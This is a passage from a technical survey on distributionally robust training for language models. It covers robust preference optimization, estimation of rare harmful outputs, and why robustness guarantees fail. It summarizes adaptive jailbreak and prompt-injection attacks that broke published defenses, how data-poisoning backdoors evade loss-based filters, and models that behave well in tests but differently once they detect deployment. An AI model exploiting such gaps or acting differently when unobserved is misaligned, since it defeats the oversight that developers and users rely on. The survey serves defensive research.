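With group sets, the adversary can change only the weight on each known group of raters. Suppose one group, with 80% of raters, prefers one answer and a second group, with the other 20%, prefers the other. Ordinary DPO gives the majority's choice a margin of log 4 ≈ 1.39, with losses of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The group-robust margin is 0, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids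 this compromise by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group, but the prompt must then identify each user's group at deployment.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a robust preference-learning method, with a squared loss in place of the DPO loss, on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. A small model, Gemma-2B, was trained to prefer each country's most popular answer to a randomly chosen alternative. During training, the adversary put more weight on the two countries where the model started out worst. The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst country than the ordinary version had on its own. This result is relevant to deployments where an opponent can choose the country but not the question. Ramesh and colleagues add that the method offers little benefit when groups are equally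 large and equally hard to learn.

RLHF has two steps, and Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make both robust. They first fit the reward model to the worst distribution of comparisons within a total-variation or chi-square limit. They then train the language model for the worst distribution of prompts within the same limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{D:\,d(D,D_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim D}\left[R_\pi(x)\right]$$

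Here D₀ is the distribution of training prompts, and R_π(x) is the average fitted reward of the model's answers to x, minus the usual penalty for departing from the reference model. The second step assumes that the fitted reward r̂ is correct. The adversary can change which prompts occur but not how r̂ scores the answers, so the language model can still learn to give answers that r̂ scores too highly.

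### Separate limits for groups, prompts and labels

A single uncertainty ball around the preference comparisons limits every kind of change with the same radius. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) instead gives the adversary three separate budgets, which limit how much weight it can move between groups, how far it can perturb each prompt's embedding, and what share ρ of the preference labels it can reverse.

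The label budget has an exact formula. Reversing a label changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), which is larger by exactly m. The adversary therefore reverses labels only when m is positive, and the worst-case loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)+\rho\,\max(m,0)$$

For ρ below one half, this loss is smallest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where the model's implied probability that a rater prefers y⁺ is 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the optimal margin is 2.94 and the implied probability is 95%. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so minimizing it pushes that probability toward 100%.

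Jian and Yang start from an average transport budget for the prompts, but their algorithm also limits the perturbation of each prompt. In practice, their method is close to the embedding attacks used in adversarial training, applied to ordinary preference data instead of harmful requests.

### Results under changed preferences

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly favored fearful text, then tested it as the preferences shifted toward angry text. DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse farther from it, while both robust versions of DPO stayed steady.

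Jian and Yang ran a harder test with text from the same source. They changed the mix of six clusters of examples, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the simulated preferences, first separately and then together. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked the two answers correctly.

| Training | No shift, average (%) | All three shifts, average (%) | All three shifts, worst group (%) |
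|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.87 | 84.21 | 78.76 |
| Group weights only | 84.90 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| Prompt perturbations only | 85.93 | 84.37 | 79.65 |
| Label reversals only | 85.64 | 83.24 | 76.11 |
| All three | 86.95 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

Prompt perturbations alone provided two-thirds of the gain in average accuracy and nine-tenths of the gain for the worst group. Group weights alone did slightly worse than DPO, even though the mix of groups had changed. The results also depended on the model. On Llama-3.2-1B, Wasserstein DPO had lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO under every shift and with no shift.

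Both teams also trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences from the same reward model and tested it on six standard benchmarks of skills such as following precise instructions (IFEval) and solving hard mathematics problems (MATH). For each robust method, the table shows the setting with the best IFEval score.

| Benchmark (%) | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KL DPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang | Three budgets, Jian and Yang |
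|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| MATH | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| GPQA | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| MuSR | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, KL reweighting raised scores by 13 points on IFEval and 19 on MATH, but lowered them by 8 on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. However, Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO model is within 3 points of the KL model on all six benchmarks. The teams prepared their data differently, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that much of the gain from KL reweighting came from avoiding damage done by one particular DPO run.

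Nobody in these experiments searched for the preferences or prompts that would hurt a given model most. Jian and Yang did test one deliberate attack, in which an adversary reverses the labels of the training pairs with the largest reward differences. Their method did best when the adversary reversed many labels, and a rival method did well when the adversary reversed few. The test preferences were clean, so the experiment measures resistance to corrupted training data, not to an attack on the deployed model.

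### Reweighting parts of an answer

A long answer to a mathematics problem may contain one bad step among many good ones, and a weight on the whole answer treats them alike. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization* therefore lets the adversary reweight pieces of answers. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, build it on RTO, a form of RLHF that rewards individual tokens. Each update has four steps:

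1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The trainer cuts each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, placing the cuts at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%.
3. The trainer averages the training loss over the tokens in each span.
4. The model takes a step on the worst-case loss over a KL or chi-square ball of span weights. The radius is 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-square.

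At the start of an update, a token's loss is the negative of its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the token was than the model's usual choice. High-loss spans therefore turned out worse than expected.

The mathematics rows in the table are for Llama3-8B and the coding rows for Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning means training directly on example answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Supervised fine-tuning | RTO | KL spans | Chi-square spans |
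|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 61.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 84.8 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 came from the chi-square version and equals 22 of 500 problems in a single training run. Without the division into spans, that version scored only 18.6%. The 2.7-point gain on LiveCodeBench came from the KL version, where it only tied with supervised fine-tuning.

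It is doubtful that these gains come from robustness to shift. The largest gain in mathematics was on English GSM8K, which Jin and colleagues describe as the benchmark nearest to the training data, while scores on the Spanish translation rose by less than 2 points. The shifts tested were ordinary changes of benchmark, and they note that the method has no formal guarantee against adversarial failures. The method's ambiguity set contains reweightings of the model's own answers in one batch, so it doesn't describe what users might send.

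### Searching for a robust instruction

A developer who can't retrain a model can still choose the instruction placed before each user's input. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for an instruction with a high worst-case score over an ambiguity set of task weights. The abstract reports a gain of 25 to 30 points for rewriting informal text formally, but the paper's table shows a rise from 63% to 68%. Across 32 tasks, mean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.6%; accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on 8 and fell on 6. The lowest accuracy on any task was 15% both before and after, which is disappointing for a method that targets the worst case. The tasks were fixed benchmarks, and no opponent adapted to the chosen instruction.

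### Rare answers and rare prompts

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that has produced many safe answers can still produce a harmful one. Harm therefore has two different tails, one across the answers to each prompt and one across prompts. Suppose one model always answers 1 of 100 prompts harmfully and the rest safely, while a second answers every prompt harmfully 1% of the time. Each harmful answer counts as a loss of 1. The table shows the average harm and the CVaR at α = 0.1 for each tail.

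| | Average harm | Worst tenth of answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | Worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Second model | 1% | 10% | 1% |

An attacker who finds the bad prompt succeeds against the first model on the first attempt. The attacker can use any prompt against the second model, but needs 100 attempts on average to succeed.

Real models can give rare harmful answers that a single sample would probably miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These results depend heavily on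 the accuracy of the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers, about 63% of the requests would be counted as receiving a harmful answer even if every answer were safe. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge makes such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model that they have steered toward harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, so an answer 1,000 times as likely under the copy counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

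Even rewording a request in ways that looked harmless changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimated probability for one wording is little protection against an attacker who tries others. Angell and colleagues can also predict the worst risk among unseen requests, but only if those requests resemble the test set.

Rare answers are hard to train away for the same reason that they are hard to measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers an answer's probability only when the model happens to produce it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find low-reward answers, sampling them roughly in proportion to

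$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

These are the weights of a KL adversary that reweights answers instead of prompts, where β is the inverse of λ. The main model then learns to make those answers less likely. In a toy test with one prompt and two-token answers, ordinary methods soon stopped reducing the probability of swear words, while this one kept lowering it with almost no loss of average reward. Zhao and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial attacks, a result more relevant to security than the toy test.

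### Choosing the risk level at use

Earlier risk-averse RLHF maximized CVaR of the reward at a fixed α, so a developer who wanted a different α had to train another model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{x}\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\right],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\alpha)$$

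G is the reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference model, and CVaR here is the average over the *lowest* α fraction of answers. During training, the method draws α at random, and a small network predicts the tail cutoff. Another network uses α to blend several sets of adjustments to the model's parameters, which controlled risk more reliably than stating α in the prompt. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model nearly matched models trained separately for each α.

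The objective computes CVaR over the answers to each prompt, then takes a plain average over prompts. If the model fails on a rare kind of prompt, lowering α doesn't give that kind of prompt more weight, even though an attacker can send it every time.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the model is nearly optimal at closely spaced values of α, it is also nearly optimal between them. The proof covers how well the model follows a given α, but not which α to use. They argue that no single value suits both medical advice and creative writing. Rare harms make the choice harder. Suppose one answer in 10,000 earns a reward of −100 and the rest earn 0. CVaR is −0.1 at α = 0.1 and −1 at α = 0.01. It reaches −100 only at α = 0.0001, where the trainer would need about 10,000 answers per prompt to see one bad answer on average. A user who wants harmful answers would choose the least cautious setting available,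 so a public service would have to fix α itself or limit the range.

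## Attacks that the ambiguity set does not cover

The DRO guarantee still holds against an attacker who adapts to the finished model's weaknesses, because the adversary in DRO already sees the model before choosing a distribution. For the linear classifier with a type-1 robust risk of 0.30 at radius 0.1, attackers can't push the average hinge loss above 0.30 without moving the inputs by more than 0.1 on average, however long they probe the model.

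The guarantee fails if the attack lies outside the set. It also fails if training only approximated the worst case, because the computed robust risk is then too low. If someone has tampered with the training data, the set is centered on the wrong distribution.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a model fails badly on one odd input, a *trigger*, that makes up a share p of one in a million of the training distribution. To make the trigger as common as possible, a reweighting adversary raises its weight and lowers all the others by the same factor. That leaves one unknown, the trigger's new share q. The KL and chi-square balls of radius ρ require, respectively,

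$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\rho,\qquad \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\le\rho$$

and CVaR caps q at p/α.

| Ambiguity set | Largest share of traffic | One request in | Needed to cover an attacker who always sends the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.1 | 1.2% | 84 | Radius 13.8 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.2 | 0.045% | 2,200 | Radius of about 1,000,000 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.001% | 100,000 | α = 0.000001 |

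The KL ball allows the most because a large weight t adds about t log t to the KL divergence but about t² to the chi-square. Even so, if the model's loss is 6 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, its KL robust risk is only 0.07, while an attacker who sends the trigger every time causes an average loss of 6. The table also applies only when the adversary uses its whole budget on the trigger. If the model has more common weaknesses, the adversary will use most of the budget on those.

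All of this assumes that the trigger is in the training sample. A sample of 100,000 examples has a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the trigger has zero weight in all three ambiguity sets at any radius.

A Wasserstein adversary can create the trigger by moving other examples, but its radius limits how much probability it can move that far. If the trigger is at least 5 away from every training example, a type-1 adversary with radius 0.1 can move at most 2% of the probability onto the trigger, and a type-2 adversary with the same radius at most 0.04%. A pointwise adversary that can move each example by at most 0.1 can't create the trigger at all. Covering an attacker who always sends the trigger would require a radius of at least 5 in all three cases, and a ball that large would include many distributions that no attacker would produce.

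### When distance does not follow meaning

For text, the effort an attack takes has little to do with how far it moves the prompt in the metric. Translating a request takes seconds, but it replaces every token, so the translation's embedding may lie far from the original's. CAT's perturbations also keep the number of tokens fixed, so a translation of a different length is outside its ambiguity set however large the perturbation limit is. Training may still generalize to such prompts, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

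A larger limit doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the metric places a harmful request at distance 8 from its translation and 3 from a harmless request that differs by one word. Any limit large enough to cover the translation also covers the harmless request, which the model then learns to refuse. A limit of 5 is worse, because it covers the harmless request but not the translation.

Hu and colleagues separate two errors in adversarial training. The first is that the training prompts cover too little of natural language, and DAT was built to fix this. The second is that the search misses the worst perturbation near a given prompt. They argue that standard methods reduce only the second error.

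They also distinguish prompts that exploit one model's quirks from ordinary-sounding prompts that draw harmful answers from many models because those models learned from much of the same data. In their tests on five other models, the ordinary-sounding prompts transferred much better than GCG's. An attacker can therefore develop such prompts on his own model without probing the target.

### Searches that miss the worst input

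Even if the attack lies inside the ambiguity set, the guarantee depends on finding the exact worst case. Gradient ascent can miss it, as Sinha and colleagues showed for ReLU networks.

Reweighting can make such a miss more harmful by reducing the prompt's influence on training. WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, can weight a prompt only by the loss that its attack found. Suppose the true worst loss near some prompt is 6, but the attack finds only 1. With λ = 5, the prompt gets a weight proportional to e^(1/5) instead of e^(6/5), which is 37% of what it should have relative to the other prompts.

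If the inner search is weak, a test that uses a similar search won't reveal the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defense, using a large computing budget, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

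Three of the defenses trained the model on adversarial examples. Against one, MetaSecAlign, 2% of a standard benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted attacks. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed on every behavior tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with the history of image classifiers, where training on precomputed or weak attacks also failed. For those classifiers, only training that searched for new attacks at every step gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

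A min-max objective alone was not enough either. Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, was trained against an adversary with such an objective, and its developers reported that it missed almost no injections. Nasr and colleagues still got the protected model to perform the attacker's task over 80% of the time, about the same rate as without the detector. Their injected text redefined the terms of the user's task, a kind of attack that the detector's training apparently had not covered.

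Unlike these three training defenses, CAT puts a strong search inside the training loop. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested it in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, using a language model as the attacker. The attacker has access only to the target's answers, and repeated training makes it more likely to write prompts that a judge scores as successful. The table shows success rates on 60 behaviors, with 512 attempts each.

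| Attack on Llama3-8B | No defense (%) | CAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53 | 2 |
| Best-of-N | 73 | 0 |
| PAIR, larger budget | 33 | 15 |
| Inpainting | 58 | 12 |
| Jailbreak-R1, an earlier trained attacker | 72 | 42 |
| New attacker, trained against the target | 73 | 57 |

CAT removes nearly all of the risk when measured with GCG, but only about a fifth when measured with the new attacker. The attacker still succeeded 53% of the time on 40 other behaviors that it had not trained on.

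The 57% may be too high, though. The attacker trained on scores from the same automatic judge that measured its success, so it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues found that automatic judges can overstate success rates by as much as 213%. They corrected the results for some models using one human annotator's labels, and the new attacker kept a clear lead, but CAT was not one of those models.

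An attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested, just as a robust risk applies only to its ambiguity set. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests published defenses by searching for fluent text that optimizes the quantity each defense computes. It presents its figures as results from a harder test, not as corrections to the original papers. On this view, the early near-zero rates could be accurate for the attacks of the time but a poor guide to how the defenses would perform against later ones.

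In tests of newer commercial models, attack success also depends on adaptation, though none of the tests isolates the effect of robust training. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and almost all fixed disguises, and most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts step by step. Newer versions were not always more robust.

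Resistance can also mean that an attack takes more money or time to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. It found none below about $14,000 for two of the four models, and costs across the four differed more than a hundredfold. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Both sets of results can hold because an attacker with more expert time can find jailbreaks that a cheaper search misses. A DRO guarantee, by contrast, would hold however much the attacker spent, as long as the attack stayed in the ambiguity set.

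### Poisoned training data

We have assumed so far that no one has tampered with the training data. If an attacker can add records, DRO may give those records extra weight, as Hashimoto and colleagues warned.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, CVaR and chi-square training were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated. Removing the 1,000 records that ERM fitted worst made both methods accurate and stable. Randomly reversing 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ERM but badly hurt the two robust methods.

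Their remedy assumes that a share ε of the training distribution may be corrupt, and minimizes

$$\inf_{P'}\left\{\sup_{D_f(Q\|P')\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;:\;P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P\ \text{ for some }\tilde P\right\}$$

In practice, the trainer drops the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies ordinary DRO to the rest. For the ten requests with losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, ε = 0.1 removes the tenth request, and CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from 4.0 to 1.56. Removing the tenth request is an improvement if it is a corrupted record, but if it is a genuine request on which the model fails, the trainer has discarded the case an attacker would use.

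Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model labels as toxic or not. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
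| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on plain DRO in every comparison, but the chi-square gain on CelebA is well within the margin of error. The experiments used group labels in the validation data to choose each model, and a developer may not have those labels. The errors in these datasets also arose naturally, whereas an attacker would choose more damaging ones.

DORO's guarantee covers arbitrary corruption. If the loss has a bounded second moment, the model that minimizes the DORO objective has a CVaR on clean data within order √ε of the best possible, and no method can improve on that rate. A second theorem bounds the worst group's mean loss, but it is weaker. With a smallest group of 10% and ε = 1%, its bound is at least 3.0 times the limit on the root-mean-square loss, while the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality alone gives 3.2 times that limit for any model.

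Corrupted records can also push the clean distribution outside the Wasserstein ball. If an attacker moves 1% of the data a distance of 1,000, the clean distribution may be about 10 away from the training data, far outside any reasonable radius. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) therefore lets a share ε of the probability change freely before measuring the distance. It also limits the variance of every distribution in the larger set to exclude absurd ones.

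Suppose the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, and the best model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. For type-1 balls in d dimensions, the trained model's excess loss on clean data is then at most of order

$$L\left(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

They also prove that no method can do better in general. With 1% contamination, ignoring constants, the second term is 0.1L in one dimension and L in 100 dimensions. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the features, k replaces d.

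Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that this set suits outliers in deployment better than outliers in training. As the radius shrinks to zero and the variance limit is relaxed, the objective becomes the average of the highest 1 − ε fraction of the losses. For the ten requests and ε = 0.1, this average drops one of the zeros and equals 1.11, whereas DORO with no allowance for shift drops the 6 and gives 0.44. Protection against distant outliers therefore has to come from the variance limit. Li et al. also criticize DORO because its guarantee applies to the exact minimizer and nobody has shown that its algorithm finds one.

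Their own method treats contamination and shift separately. An attacker first inspects the clean sample and replaces a share ε of it, and the deployment distribution then shifts within a type-1 ball around the *clean* population. The method covers linear scores with convex losses that have a bounded slope, such as the hinge and logistic losses. For these, the robust risk equals the average loss plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so only the average loss needs protection from corruption. At each training step, the method replaces the usual weighted average of the inputs with an estimate that a small share of corrupted inputs can't move far.

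The result comes within order

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

of the lowest robust risk. Here σ is the largest standard deviation of the inputs in any direction, ζ the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the score, and w\* the best weights. The error doesn't grow with the number of features, although the number of examples needed does. Cutting contamination from 4% to 1% halves the bound. For linear models, the advantage over Nietert and colleagues is smaller than this comparison suggests, since their bound also avoids d when k is small. But the version of their bound for finite samples adds a sampling term that generally shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Neither guarantee covers the training of a large neural network.

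Some poisoned records also escape any filter based on losses. To plant a *backdoor*, an attacker adds examples that pair a secret trigger with the answer he wants. At first these examples have high losses, so DRO may make the model learn them faster. Once the model has learned to give the attacker's answer, their losses are low, and neither DRO nor DORO singles them out. In October 2025 AISI said its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests data poisoning may be easier than previously believed.

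### Models that recognize deployment

A model might also behave well when an input looks like training or a test, and differently when it looks like real use. Signs of real use then act as the trigger, and ordinary traffic contains them, so no attacker has to send anything. If such inputs make up one in a million training examples and nearly all of deployment, the table of rare triggers applies, and its three ambiguity sets are far too small to cover this shift.

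Robust training protects against a model that behaves well in tests but not in deployment only if the ambiguity set contains inputs that the model treats as deployment and the loss measures its behavior on them. Otherwise, this model has the same robust risk as one that behaves well everywhere, and the objective does not favor either. A larger radius does not help if the model still treats every input in the set as a test.

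In maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret-based training failed in the same way when the adversary couldn't produce separating levels. For a language model, the developer would have to produce inputs that the model can't tell from real use, which becomes harder as the model gets better at noticing the difference.
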